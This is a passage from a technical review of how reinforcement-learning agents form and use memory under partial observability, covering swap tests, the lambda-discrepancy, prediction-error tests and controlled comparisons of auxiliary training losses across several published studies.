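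Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained LSTM agents to reach a given point in unfamiliar houses when they could sense only their own movement. The agents succeeded 95% of the time, while agents without memory almost never did. Although the agents had no collision sensor, a linear probe detected collisions from their memory state with 98% accuracy, and 10 of the 3,072 components were enough for 96%. The experiment also moved a memory from one agent to another.

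After an agent had reached its goal, the researchers gave its final memory state to a second agent at the original starting point. The second agent performed far better than it would have without that memory, and it took shortcuts past the first agent's detours. The memory had kept the parts of the house that mattered for reaching the goal and lost the excursions. Because a different network read the memory, the experiment shows directly that the contents were usable, but only indirectly that the first agent used them.

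*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* intervened on the input instead. Each agent received an echo of its own last message, which the researchers sometimes altered. An altered echo looks like any other message, so an agent can recognise the error only by comparing the echo with what it remembers sending. After an alteration, the probability that the agent would speak again rose by 0.23. It did not rise measurably in agents trained with echoes from unrelated episodes. The GRUs therefore both stored and used a record of the intended message.

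The fullest version of the swap test used robots that store past observations in a memory bank instead of a recurrent vector. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) used a task in which a robot must return a block to the tray it came from. By then both trays are empty, so nothing in the current input shows which one is correct. For each of two trained policies, they replaced the stored history during an episode with one in which the block had come from the other tray. In all 48 continuations per policy, the robot then headed for the tray indicated by the replacement history and failed the task. When they put back the robot's own history as a control, 48 of 48 continuations succeeded with one policy and 47 of 48 with the other.

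The same study shows that testing whether history changes a robot's actions is not enough, because the actions can change without being correct. It compared the robot's next actions after pairs of different histories that led to an identical present. In the tray task, changing the history changed the action in all 64 pairs, but the robot chose correctly only 73% of the time, and it was right for both histories under all three random seeds in only 20 pairs. In a later stage of a block-swapping task, the action changed in all 24 pairs, yet the robot always headed for the same tray after both histories.

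Timing can also cause the opposite error, because a test made too early can miss an effect that appears later. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the history early in an episode, the robot's next movements did not yet favour either tray, although every run later went to the tray that the new history indicated. In the T-maze, too, the agent goes right until the junction whatever the sign showed, so the experimenter would have to wait until then to see the effect of a swap.

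## Tests that need no access to the hidden state

Probes and estimates of mutual information require the true hidden state, which is rarely available outside a simulator. Hospital records don't include the patient's true condition, and a robot's log doesn't list the objects its sensors missed. An experimenter who has only observations, actions and rewards can still check whether two ways of estimating future reward agree, and measure how well the features predict future observations.

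### Two ways to estimate a value

In this test, "value" means the expected discounted reward from following a fixed policy, which need not be optimal. Suppose first that the agent has no memory, so its value estimate V depends only on the current observation.

Monte Carlo estimation waits for the episode to end and averages the discounted rewards that followed each observation. One-step temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. After each step it adds the reward to the discounted estimate for the next observation, and moves the old estimate towards that sum. With enough data, the two methods settle at

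```
V_MC(o) = E[ r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … | o_t = o ]
V_TD(o) = E[ r_t + γ V_TD(o_{t+1}) | o_t = o ]
```

If every observation reveals the state, the two are equal, because the next observation determines what can follow. Otherwise, V_TD(o_{t+1}) averages over all the hidden states that produce o_{t+1}, including some that the agent's earlier observations rule out.

A T-maze with three moves shows the difference. The agent sees the cue, moves right to a single corridor square, moves right again to the junction, and turns. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one 0, with γ = 0.9. Under a policy that always turns up, the estimates are:

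| Observation | Monte Carlo | One-step TD |
|---|---|---|
| cue "up" | 0.81 | 0.405 |
| cue "down" | 0 | 0.405 |
| corridor | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| junction | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Monte Carlo estimates each cue's value from the discounted reward two moves later, which is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 in one maze and 0 in the other. One-step TD uses the estimated value of the corridor instead. The corridor has a single estimate that averages the two mazes, so both cues get 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405.

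The gap disappears if the agent uses one bit of memory to store the cue. The junction then splits into two cases with values 1 and 0, and the corridor splits into two cases with values 0.9 and 0. Both methods now give 0.81 and 0 for the cues.

Errors of this kind can seriously harm an agent. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) gives an exact solution for a case in which an agent observes and controls one variable that a hidden variable also affects. The best memoryless policy has a control cost only 10.4% higher than the ideal controller's, but an actor-critic agent with a one-step TD critic does not converge to that policy. The critic has no term for the hidden variable, so it fits the unexplained motion by increasing the curvature of its value estimate to 16.7, when the true curvature is 1.11. The actor then corrects far too strongly,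 and its average update reaches zero only at a policy whose control cost is 35% higher than that of the best memoryless one. Training the critic on rewards from more steps before relying on its own estimates moves this point back to the optimum. In Gözel's deep learning experiments, this change helped but adding memory did not.

### The λ-discrepancy

TD(λ), which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, covers the range between the two methods. Let G⁽ⁿ⁾ be the sum of the next n discounted rewards plus the discounted estimate for the observation that follows them. TD(λ) trains on a weighted average:

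```
G^λ = (1 − λ) [ G⁽¹⁾ + λ G⁽²⁾ + λ² G⁽³⁾ + … ]
```

With λ = 0 this is one-step TD, and as λ approaches 1 it becomes Monte Carlo. In the three-move maze, the value estimates for the two cues are 0.405(1 + λ²) and 0.405(1 − λ²), so they move further apart as λ rises.

Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, turn this into a test. They estimate the value of each action after each observation with two different settings of λ and measure how far apart the results are:

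```
Λ = √ E[ ( Q^{λ₁}(o, a) − Q^{λ₂}(o, a) )² ]
```

Here the Q values are those of the fixed policy, and the average is over the observations and actions that occur under it. In the maze, the gap between the values for λ = 0 and λ = 1 is 0.405 on the first of the three steps and zero on the other two, so Λ is about 0.23 if every step counts equally.

Allen and colleagues prove that Λ is zero for every policy if each observation can come from only one hidden state. For partially observed problems, they prove that if any policy produces a gap (a nonzero Λ), almost every policy does. The exceptions have measure zero, so a policy drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one. The proof uses the fact that the gap is an analytic function of the policy's action probabilities, and such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero.

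In the maze, if the policy turns upward with probability p, Monte Carlo estimates values of 0.81p and 0.81(1 − p) for the two cues, while one-step TD always estimates 0.405. The estimates differ by 0.81 × |p − ½|, which is zero only when p = ½. The two methods therefore agree for an agent that turns up or down with equal probability, even though remembering the cue would double its expected reward from 0.405 to 0.81.

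### When the gap is too small to see

The gap is almost never zero, but it can be very small. At p = 0.6 it is 0.081 at each cue. Each return is either 0.81 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.4, so the experimenter needs about 100 episodes per cue to bring the standard error of the Monte Carlo estimate down to half the gap. At p = 0.51 this takes about 10,000 episodes. In this maze the test is weakest when the policy chooses almost at random, as new policies usually do.

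Long delays also shrink the gap unless one of the λ values is very close to 1. In a maze with 50 moves before the turn, the λ² in the formula for the cues becomes λ⁵⁰. With λ = 0.95 this is 0.077, so the gap between that estimate and the one-step TD estimate is only about 8% of the full gap.

In some problems no policy produces a gap. In Parity Check, an example from Allen and colleagues, the agent sees red or blue, then pink or cyan, and then chooses between two actions. One action is correct if the colours belong to the same family (red with pink, or blue with cyan), and the other is correct otherwise. All four combinations are equally likely, so no single colour helps predict the reward. Every observation therefore has an expected return of zero under every memoryless policy, so the two estimates always agree.

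They found that almost any randomly chosen one-bit memory makes a gap appear, as do slight changes to the starting probabilities. An experimenter who finds no gap can therefore repeat the test with a different policy and with some random memory added. A gap that appears only after adding memory still shows that the observations alone were not enough.

### Training a memory to close the gap

The gap can serve as a training objective as well as a test. Allen and colleagues first tried this on small textbook problems, including a T-maze with a corridor of five squares. For each problem, they generated 100 random policies and kept the one with the largest gap. They held that policy fixed and adjusted a memory function for 20,000 steps to reduce the gap between λ = 0 and λ = 1. They then trained a policy that could use the memory. Over 30 runs, the learned memories raised the returns of the trained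 policies. On Parity Check, where memoryless policies could not beat random choice, policies with a learned memory improved.

These experiments computed the gap from a full model of each problem, including its hidden states. They show that the objective works, but not that an agent without such a model could use it. In the T-maze, results were less consistent when the average weighted each observation by how often it occurs, because the agent observes the corridor much more often than the cues.

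For larger problems, they gave a recurrent proximal policy optimization agent two critics that read the same GRU. Each critic learns with its own λ, and an extra loss pulls the two together:

```
critic loss = β (V₁ − V₂)² + (1 − β) (error of V₁ + error of V₂)
```

The ordinary error terms prevent the critics from both predicting the same meaningless constant. The gradient of the extra loss also reaches the GRU, which can reduce the disagreement between the critics by storing information that the one-step estimate lacks. The second critic adds about 12% more parameters.

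The test problems were Battleship on a 10 × 10 grid, where the agent learns only whether its last shot hit; a version of PacMan with 11 yes-or-no sensor readings; and two sizes of RockSample, in which a rover uses an unreliable sensor to tell good rocks from bad. Over 30 runs per problem, the agent with the extra loss learned faster and finished with higher returns than the ordinary recurrent agent on all four. In the larger RockSample, the ordinary agent learned to drive straight to the exit for a reward of 10 and never improved on that. The extra loss made no difference on the small textbook problems, because both agents were already close to optimal.

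Some of this advantage may have come from tuning. Allen and colleagues used a search to choose each agent's settings. The agent with the extra loss had five options for its second λ and four for β, so the search covered 20 combinations for every one available to the ordinary agent. The search also included agents with two critics and β = 0 but never selected them, so the second critic alone does not explain the gain. The selected λ values were far apart on all four problems, such as 0.1 and 0.95, as the theory would suggest.

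A later study by an overlapping group, *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025), makes the explanation less certain. The group ran the same kind of agent on a wider set of problems, with 30 runs each. This agent, an ordinary recurrent agent and a transformer all did better than a memoryless agent and worse than one that received more of the state. But the hyperparameter search selected λ = 0.95 for both critics in a T-maze with a corridor of 10 squares, and 0.5 for both in the larger RockSample. Two critics with the same λ have the same target, so their disagreement does not measure partial observability. If the extra loss helped in those two problems, it must have done so for another reason, perhaps because making two critics agree steadies their training.

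### Predicting future observations

The other test measures how well the features predict the agent's next observation. It is a practical version of the observation-predictive standard, and the error is measurable because the agent receives the real observation one step later.

*Future Prediction Can be a Strong Evidence of Good History Representation* (Kwon, Yang and colleagues, 2024) separates prediction from control by alternating between two phases. In the first, an encoder summarizes the history, and a second network uses that summary and a list of planned actions to predict the observations that follow. Both networks learn only from the prediction error. In the second phase, the encoder is fixed, and proximal policy optimization trains a policy on its output. Reward never changes the encoder directly, although the policy affects which histories the encoder learns from. In most of the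 tasks, the predicted observation includes a coded version of the reward.

This separation makes it possible to save encoders at different stages of training and compare their prediction errors with the returns of policies that use them:

| Task | What the agent has to carry forward | Did lower prediction error go with higher return? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world with a hidden target | many noisy hints about whether it is getting closer | yes |
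| Repeat Previous | the suit of the card dealt k steps ago | yes |
| Autoencode | a sequence of cards, to name in reverse | yes |
| Battleship, Minesweeper, Concentration | shots, squares or cards already revealed | not reliably |

In the card tasks, poor prediction always went with low returns, partly because of how the tasks work. In Repeat Previous, each observation shows whether the agent's last guess was right. A random guess is right a quarter of the time, so without memory the outcome has 0.81 bits of uncertainty. If the features hold the suit from k steps ago, the outcome of any guess is certain. The prediction error therefore measures the same memory that the agent needs to earn reward.

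The test can also reveal a memory problem before policy training starts. Trained on data from a random policy, a transformer learned to predict the outcome perfectly with k as high as 64, while a GRU had difficulty beyond k = 10. If a GRU agent did badly at k = 30, this difficulty would explain why.

In the longer games, returns sometimes stayed low even though prediction was accurate. To find out why, Kwon and colleagues trained an encoder on the hard version of Minesweeper together with a simple rule that always picks the square with the highest predicted immediate reward. The rule achieved an average return of 0.1186. They then fixed the encoder and trained a new policy on its features from scratch. The new policy's final return depended strongly on how many episodes went into each update. The low returns therefore came from noisy policy updates, not from missing information, but the returns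 alone could not have distinguished between the two.

### Choosing an encoder for patient records

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* applies the prediction test where the true state is unavailable. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and the study uses records from 18,377 intensive care stays. Each observation has 38 entries, such as heart rate, blood pressure and age. A GRU reads the measurements and treatments so far, and its output is used to reconstruct the current observation and predict the next one.

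The researchers divided the records into steps of 1, 2, 4 or 8 hours. For each step length, they tried five vector sizes and six learning rates, and kept the version that predicted best on patients outside the training set. At every step length, the best version used a vector of 128 numbers, the largest size they tried. The search therefore doesn't show at what size larger vectors stop helping. It also doesn't show that choosing a treatment requires 128 numbers.

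They then learned treatment policies from the GRU's output. Trying these on patients was out of the question, so they estimated survival by giving more weight to recorded stays in which the clinicians had acted as the policy would. The table compares one set of policies on the same test patients, with records in one-hour steps:

| Step length of the encoder and policy | Prediction error | Estimated survival (95% interval) | Effective number of stays |
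|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.229 | 95.8% (93.5–97.9) | 48 |
| 2 hours | 0.268 | 96.3% (94.1–98.0) | 47 |
| 4 hours | 0.401 | 97.6% (94.0–99.4) | 26 |
| 8 hours | 0.436 | 93.3% (91.6–96.4) | 50 |

The clinicians' own figure is 94.1%. Estimated survival doesn't follow prediction error, but this is weak evidence against the test because the intervals overlap and, after weighting, each estimate rests on the equivalent of 50 stays or fewer. The errors also aren't directly comparable, because conditions eight hours ahead are harder to predict than conditions one hour ahead. Prediction error is therefore a reasonable way to choose between encoders with the same step length, but not to choose the step length.

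The survival estimates also depend on the encoder they are supposed to check. To weight the stays, the researchers used the GRU's output to estimate how likely the clinicians were to give each treatment. If that output omits something the clinicians responded to, both the policy and its evaluation will be wrong.

### How prediction rewards irrelevant detail

A prediction loss counts every part of the observation, whether or not it matters for reward. In the T-maze with a panel of ten lights, each light switches with probability 0.1 per step, so an encoder that keeps the current pattern reduces the uncertainty about each light's next setting from 1 bit to 0.47. For ten lights over the 50 moves to the junction, this lowers the loss by about 265 bits per episode. Remembering the sign lowers it by only 1 bit, when the agent turns and the reward arrives, and only if the model also has to predict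 reward.

An encoder with limited capacity would therefore learn the lights first. Even an encoder with room for both could forget the sign without anyone noticing. The unpredictable switching of the lights contributes about 235 bits to the loss per episode whatever the encoder does, and forgetting the sign would raise that total by less than half a percent.

Kwon and colleagues ran into this problem in Concentration, a game of finding matching cards. The original observation shows the whole table, and their encoder learned to predict it well but predicted the next reward poorly. In the hard version, the agent never got past the early part of the game. They suspected that the many irrelevant cards made it hard to connect an action with its reward. They kept the rules of the game but reduced the observation the encoder had to predict to the cards in play and a clearer reward code. The agent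 then learned steadily at all three difficulty levels.

The sepsis encoder may have the same problem. It is trained to forecast the measurements but not survival, which is the only source of reward. A measurement that is easy to forecast but irrelevant to treatment can therefore take up space in the vector.

### Where the two tests disagree

The gap between value estimates responds only to things that affect reward under the current policy, while prediction error responds to everything in the prediction target. The T-maze and Parity Check provide cases in which the tests give opposite answers:

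| Case | Gap between value estimates | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze, no memory, turns at random, reward in the target | none | too high |
| Parity Check, no memory, reward in the target | none | too high |
| T-maze, no memory, always turns up, reward not in the target | present | as low as possible |
| T-maze with lights, remembers the sign but drops the lights | none | too high |

In the first two cases, the agent needs memory, and only prediction error reveals this. In the third, the sign never affects a later observation, so an encoder can discard it and still predict perfectly. In the last case, the agent has everything it needs, and the high prediction error wrongly suggests otherwise.

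The tests also differ in what counts as a good result. The gap should be zero, although noise and partly trained critics keep it higher in practice, but the lowest possible prediction error is usually unknown. For the hidden variable that flips with probability 0.1 and produces readings that are right 80% of the time, an agent without memory faces 1 bit of uncertainty about the next reading. Even an agent told the variable's exact current value would face 0.83 bits. A measured error of 0.9 bits could therefore come from a poor memory or a nearly perfect one, and the experimenter can only compare it with the errors of other encoders on the same data.

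Both tests could be run on the sepsis records. For the clinicians' own decisions, the Monte Carlo estimate is the survival rate among patients with similar features, and a TD critic could learn from the same stays. If the two estimates differed by more than noise, the 128 features would be missing something that affects survival under ordinary care. If they did not, the features could still lack the information needed to choose a better treatment. In the T-maze, for example, an agent that turns at random shows no gap between the estimates even though it has forgotten the sign.

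## Which training signals produce useful memory: controlled comparisons

Prediction error can serve as a training signal alongside reward or instead of it. When rewards are rare, or arrive long after the event that mattered, reward alone gives a network little guidance about what to remember. A prediction loss may provide that guidance, but it may also fill the memory with information the agent doesn't need. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change only the loss.

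### The losses

In an ordinary recurrent agent, the only training signal is the control loss, which measures errors in the value estimates or makes rewarding actions more likely. Its gradient passes through the policy and value layers into the memory. The alternatives add a second term with a weight w:

```
reward only         L = L_control
next features       L = L_control + w ‖ g(z_t, a_t) − stop(z_{t+1}) ‖²
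next observation    L = L_control + w ‖ g(z_t, a_t) − o_{t+1} ‖²
true state          L = L_control − w log p(s_t | z_t)
```

The small network g learns to make the prediction, and p(s_t | z_t) is the probability that a similar network assigns to the true state. The agent uses neither network when it acts, so the last loss needs the true state only during training. The earlier losses that make two value estimates agree or align the memory with a value gradient have the same additive form.

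The "stop" in the next-features loss is the stopped gradient described earlier, which keeps the target fixed. Suppose a sign comes into view unpredictably on the next square, and the encoder represents it by a feature of +f or −f. The best prediction is 0, so the loss is f². If the gradient also passes through the target, a learning rate of 0.01 multiplies f by 0.98 at every update, and only 13% of it remains after 100 updates. The loss falls because the encoder is losing its representation of the sign. Stopping the gradient prevents this loss from changing f.

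Ni and colleagues checked this by measuring the rank of the features, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. In simulated locomotion tasks, their encoders began with the full rank of 50. When the gradient passed through the target, the rank fell sharply and returns were lower. To stop the gradient, one can compute the target with a copy of the current encoder or with a moving average of its past weights, which shifts 0.5% of the way towards the current weights at each update. In their partially observed tasks, only the moving average preserved the rank, although the copy lost less rank than letting the gradient through.

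These losses differ in when they give the network a reason to remember. In a T-maze of length 50, forgetting the sign has these effects:

| Loss | Where forgetting the sign raises it |
|---|---|
| Control loss | at the junction |
| Next features | nowhere |
| Next observation | nowhere, or at the junction if the target includes the reward |
| True state | at each of the 50 steps after the first |

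A recurrent network that no longer encodes the sign can still predict its own next features perfectly, because those features lack the sign too. Both prediction losses are more useful when later observations reveal what the agent should have remembered. For example, if an agent turns round in a maze, its next view may include a door it passed ten steps ago, and remembering the door immediately lowers the prediction error. The true-state loss doesn't depend on what later observations reveal. If its target includes the treasure's side, forgetting the sign adds 1 bit to the loss at every step.

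### One agent, three losses

Ni and colleagues ran the main comparison on 20 tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent sees a 7 × 7 area in front of it, encoded as 147 numbers, and has to cross rooms, avoid lava, or find keys and open doors. It earns a reward only if it completes the task, between 0.1 and 1 depending on how quickly it finishes. Every agent was a version of R2D2, the recurrent Q-network described earlier, with 128 features and an LSTM instead of a GRU. The versions differed only in the extra loss. Each trained for 4 million steps on each task with nine random seeds, for a total of 180 runs per version.

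Averaged over the tasks, the agents that predicted the next observation learned best, followed by those that predicted their next features and then those trained on reward alone. Sparse reward probably explains much of the difference. Until an agent first completes a task, every reward is 0, so the control loss doesn't train it to distinguish one history from another. An agent that predicts observations has 147 targets at every step from the beginning, and in these tasks the targets are free of noise and follow predictably from the agent's actions. The rank of the reward-only agents' features also fell during training.

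The experiment also compared joint training with a phased method, in which the encoder learned only by predicting rewards and either the next features or the next observation, while the control loss trained only the layers above it. Joint training did as well or better in both cases, and its advantage was clearest with next-feature prediction. This agrees with the theorem that correct values and self-prediction together make a separate reward model unnecessary.

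Some of the extra losses' advantage over reward alone may come from tuning. Ni and colleagues tried seven weights for each extra loss on 8 of the 20 tasks, then used the best weight on all 20. The reward-only agent had no such weight, and they kept its existing settings.

The experiment also provides little evidence about long delays. Each training sequence had 10 steps, after a 50-step burn-in that only prepared the memory state, so the gradient could reach back at most 10 steps. The agent could hold information for longer only if the memory update it learned over short sequences also worked over longer ones.

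Extra losses can also help agents that have nothing to remember. In the ordinary locomotion tasks, where the observation contains the full state, next-feature prediction greatly outperformed reward alone on all but the most complex body. So part of the gain in MiniGrid may have come from a better encoding of the current view rather than better memory.

### Irrelevant inputs

The ranking of the two prediction losses changed when the observations contained irrelevant numbers. In four fully observed locomotion tasks, Ni and colleagues added between 16 and 256 random values to each observation, drawn anew at every step and independent of everything else. For a simulated walker whose real observation has 17 numbers, adding 256 meant that only 6% of the input was relevant. As the number of distractors grew, agents that predicted observations deteriorated much faster than agents that predicted their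 own features.

An observation-predictive encoder can in theory discard such noise, but the noise still enters the prediction loss. The prediction network has to learn to ignore hundreds of targets it can't predict, and their random errors make each update noisier. Next-feature prediction takes its targets from the encoder, so they contain less noise once the encoder has learned to filter it out.

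Training on reward alone did worse still, which surprised the researchers because such an agent never has to predict the distractors. A possible reason is that a single value error reveals little about which of several hundred inputs caused it. Predicting the real part of the observation gives the encoder much more information. With 128 distractors, however, all the methods did badly on a four-legged robot whose real observation already has 111 numbers.

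These tasks required no memory, so they show how the losses affect input filtering. In a recurrent agent, irrelevant information can also occupy memory for many steps.

### Memory trained only on reward

Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite result in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*. On five tasks, agents whose memory learned only from reward outperformed agents whose memory learned to predict.

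Their memory state is not a vector but one of a few discrete values, between three and eight depending on the task. At each step, one network gives a probability for each possible new memory value, and the agent draws one at random. A second network then gives the probability of each action from the memory value. Training follows this estimate of the gradient:

```
Σ_t (rewards from step t onwards) × ∇[ log ν(m_t | m_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t) + log π(a_t | m_t) ]
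```

Here ν is the probability of the memory value the agent drew, and π is the probability of the action it took. The formula treats writing to memory as another action, so a write becomes more likely if high rewards follow it. The method therefore doesn't need backpropagation through time. In the T-maze, the write that follows the sign gets direct credit for the reward 50 steps later.

Long delays are still a problem, because all the writes in between get credit for the same reward, and each of them must also preserve the stored value. If each write has a 10% chance of flipping a stored bit, the correlation between the bit and the sign after 50 steps is 0.8^50, or about 0.00001. The agent's first write then makes almost no difference to its reward.

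Kar and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the gradient goes to zero as training continues. The agent approaches a point where small changes to the weights no longer improve its expected reward, but the policy at that point may be poor. Suppose an agent in the T-maze doesn't record the sign, and its choice of turn doesn't depend on its memory. Changing only one of these wouldn't increase the reward, because the agent needs both to use the sign when it turns. The gradient is therefore zero, even though an agent that did both would get more than twice the reward.

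The five test tasks were small:

| Task | What the agent can't see | Memory values |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze, 11 positions | which of several identical-looking positions it is in | 8 |
| Hallway, 7 × 4 grid | its position, beyond the walls next to it | 8 |
| Medical treatment | accumulated toxicity and resistance to treatment | 3 |
| Machine repair | accumulated wear | 8 |
| Pole balancing | the cart's position and the pole's angle | 4 |

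Each agent trained for 1 million steps with ten random seeds. The reward-trained memory had the better learning curve on every task. It also had the highest median when Kar and colleagues compared each run's best periodic evaluation. This measure favours methods with fluctuating results because it takes the highest of about 100 scores, and their method fluctuated considerably in the two navigation tasks.

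In the pole-balancing task, reconstructing the hidden variables exactly would require the agent to add up velocities over time, and four memory values can't store those sums precisely. A coarse summary was still enough to do better than the baselines, which fits the theoretical point that acting well can require much less than predicting well.

### Whether the two results conflict

The baselines were two versions of the approximate information state method from Subramanian and colleagues. They differ in how they measure the distance between the predicted and actual distributions. Ni and colleagues describe how this method works in practice: the encoder learns by predicting rewards and observations, and the control loss does not change it. It is therefore a phased method, which makes the two studies easier to compare:

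| What trains the memory | Ni and colleagues | Kar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Control loss only | recurrent Q-network | agent with discrete memory |
| Control loss and prediction | two versions | not tested |
| Prediction only | two versions | both baselines |

The results are compatible. Adding prediction to the control loss helped in MiniGrid, and replacing prediction with the control loss helped in the five small tasks. Kar and colleagues did not test an agent trained on both losses, which might have beaten all the agents they did test. Both studies suggest that the control loss should be able to change the memory.

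The tasks also differed in how much an agent could learn from reward alone. In four of the five small tasks, the agent receives a reward or penalty at every step. The fifth, the cheese maze, is small enough for an agent to find the goal by wandering. In MiniGrid, an agent may have to find a key, open a door and cross a room before it receives any reward.

The five wins out of five are weaker evidence for reward-only memory than they appear, because the methods differed in more than their training objective. Kar and colleagues chose the memory size and network width separately for each task, but used the original developers' standard settings for the baselines. They also reduced each baseline's vector to as many numbers as their own memory had possible values. A vector of three continuous numbers can in principle hold far more than a memory with three possible values, but it is very small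 for a recurrent network, which may make training harder. For comparison, the agents in the MiniGrid experiment had 128 features.

The comparison did not include an ordinary GRU or LSTM trained on reward, so it can't separate the effect of the reward objective from the effects of discrete memory, random writes and a different training algorithm.

### Paying for information

Reward is an especially weak training signal when the agent must give up some reward to get information it hasn't yet learned to use. *Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a room containing three boxes and a sphinx. One box, chosen at random, contains a reward of 1, and opening any box ends the episode. The agent can take a penalty of 0.2 to ask the sphinx, which reveals the correct box for a single step.

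An agent that asks and remembers the answer earns 0.8, while one that guesses earns 0.33 on average. But an agent that asks before it has learned to use the answer earns only 0.13. If it picks the right box with probability p after asking, it earns p − 0.2 on average, so asking is better than guessing only when p exceeds 0.53. Early in training, the agent therefore learns from reward not to ask. Once it stops asking, it no longer sees the answers, so it can't learn what they mean.

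The solution in Wang and colleagues is to train the memory on the true state, which the simulator supplies during training. Their agent, called Believer, learns in three phases:

- One network compresses the true state into a short code. It learns to keep what helps predict rewards and later codes, and a penalty discourages it from keeping anything that the agent can already see.
- A recurrent network learns to predict the probability distribution of this code from the history. It starts with data from an agent that acts at random.
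- Proximal policy optimization trains a policy that receives the current observation and a set of samples from the predicted distribution.

The recurrent network can learn what the sphinx's answer means before the policy has learned to ask. An agent acting at random sometimes gets an answer, which immediately improves the prediction of the current state by up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The answer improves the prediction of reward only several steps later, when the agent opens a box. When the policy begins to learn, its input already indicates the correct box.

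To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for asking, with five seeds per method. With no penalty, every method learned a nearly optimal policy. At a penalty of 0.2, Believer still learned one, and one other method made some progress. At 0.3, only Believer learned to ask. At that penalty, an agent has to use the answer correctly at least 63% of the time for asking to be worthwhile.

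Access to the true state was not enough by itself. Two of the baselines were asymmetric actor-critic methods, which give the true state to the critic during training but not to the actor. One was the method that made some progress at a cost of 0.2, and the other failed. The true state can improve the critic's judgement of an action, but the actor's memory still learns only from how well the actor's actions turn out. Believer instead trains its memory directly to predict the hidden variable.

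The prediction target also mattered. When Wang and colleagues trained the recurrent network to predict the whole state, an image of 8 × 8 × 3 numbers, the agent no longer succeeded in the basic sphinx task. Most of that image can be predicted without knowing which box is correct, so the prediction loss hardly penalises a network that forgets the correct box. Irrelevant details cause the same problem for observation prediction. Removing the penalty on visible information also seriously harmed performance in the sphinx task and in a task where the agent searches corridors for cookies.

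Believer had the best results in all five environments tested. In one, the sphinx gives a random answer half the time. If its random answers are spread evenly among the boxes, a single answer is right with probability 2/3, and two matching answers raise this to 8/9. The agent therefore has to combine answers into a belief rather than remember only the latest one. Another baseline learned to predict future observations and rewards, but in the basic sphinx task it did no better than opening a box at random. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since Believer also differs from that baseline in its architecture and training phases.

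### Describing the state in words

A more recent method trains an otherwise ordinary agent with an extra loss based on the true state. In *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) train agents to produce a short description of their situation at every step. The description gives the agent's position and direction, its goal and current subgoal, its last action, whether that action brought it closer to the goal, and what it is carrying.

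A program writes the description by filling in a fixed template, mostly from the simulator's internal state. The progress label instead depends on whether the critic's value estimate has risen or fallen. Only 24 of the description's 90 words and symbols vary. The loss averages over all 90, so once the agent has learned the fixed part, the varying part receives only 27% of the nominal weight.

The experiment used 60 tasks in a 9 × 9 grid world, with ten seeds each. The agent sees only a 5 × 5 area, doesn't know the goal or the rules, and earns a reward only at the end. Its memory was a transformer that keeps results from earlier steps. The baseline was the same agent without the extra loss:

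| Task type, 15 tasks each | Result |
|---|---|
| The goal object is already in the grid | both agents solved them |
| The agent must create the object, then reach or hold it | the extra loss helped on all 15 |
| The agent must create the object and place it beside another | the extra loss helped on 6, and neither agent solved the rest |
| The agent must also line up objects along the way | neither agent solved them |

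The extra loss therefore helped most on tasks of intermediate difficulty. The agent could learn from it to represent where it was and what it had done, but still had to learn what to do from reward. If the agent never completed a sequence of steps by chance, a better representation of its state didn't solve that problem.

Some labels were more useful than others. On one task that reward alone failed to solve, training on only the goal and subgoal gave an average return of about 0.1, while training on only position and the last action worked well. One likely reason is that the goal never changes within a task, so the agent can learn to name it without remembering anything. The agent can't see its changing coordinates, so it has to infer them from its earlier moves and views.

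Nasir and colleagues also measured how easily a probe could extract the current stage of the task from the agent's features. This became easier during training for the agent with the full description as a target, but not for the reward-only agent. This confirms that the loss changed the features, but the improvement is partly expected because the description names the current subgoal. They did not compare their method with next-feature or next-observation prediction, so the advantage may come from having any informative target at every step rather than from the true state specifically. They also tried a GRU and took the results as evidence that the method works with any memory network, but they tested the GRU on only two tasks.

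### Estimating a hidden market regime

*Deep reinforcement learning for optimal trading with partial information* (Macrì, Jaimungal and Lillo, 2026) compares ways of giving a trading agent information from a GRU. The agent trades an asset whose price tends to return to a hidden level of 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1. This level has about a 2% chance of changing at each step, so it usually lasts for dozens of steps. The agent can hold between −10 and 10 units and pays a transaction cost of 0.05 for each unit it buys or sells.

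All the agents see the current price and their own holdings. One also receives the probability of each hidden level from a GRU that learned from the true levels in simulated data. Another receives a GRU's forecast of the next price. A third receives a GRU's raw output. The researchers also made the problem harder by letting the speed of return, and then the volatility, change as well. The average rewards over 500 test episodes were:

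| Information from the GRU | Only the level changes | Level and speed change | Level, speed and volatility change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the hidden levels | 25.65 | 15.59 | 4.52 |
| Raw output | 15.70 | 8.03 | 1.28 |
| Forecast of the next price | 8.69 | 2.95 | −0.08 |

In the simplest version, an agent with no GRU earned 8.82, so the price forecast gave no benefit. An agent given the true level earned 110.17.

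The forecast could have worked better. In the simplest version, the expected next price is about 0.37 times the current price plus 0.63 times the expected hidden level, so the expected level could be calculated from an accurate forecast and the current price. Its uncertainty could not, since an expected level of 1.0 could mean that the level is definitely 1.0, or that 0.9 and 1.1 are equally likely. The forecast agent may have done poorly because it lacked this information about uncertainty, because its forecasts were inaccurate, or both.

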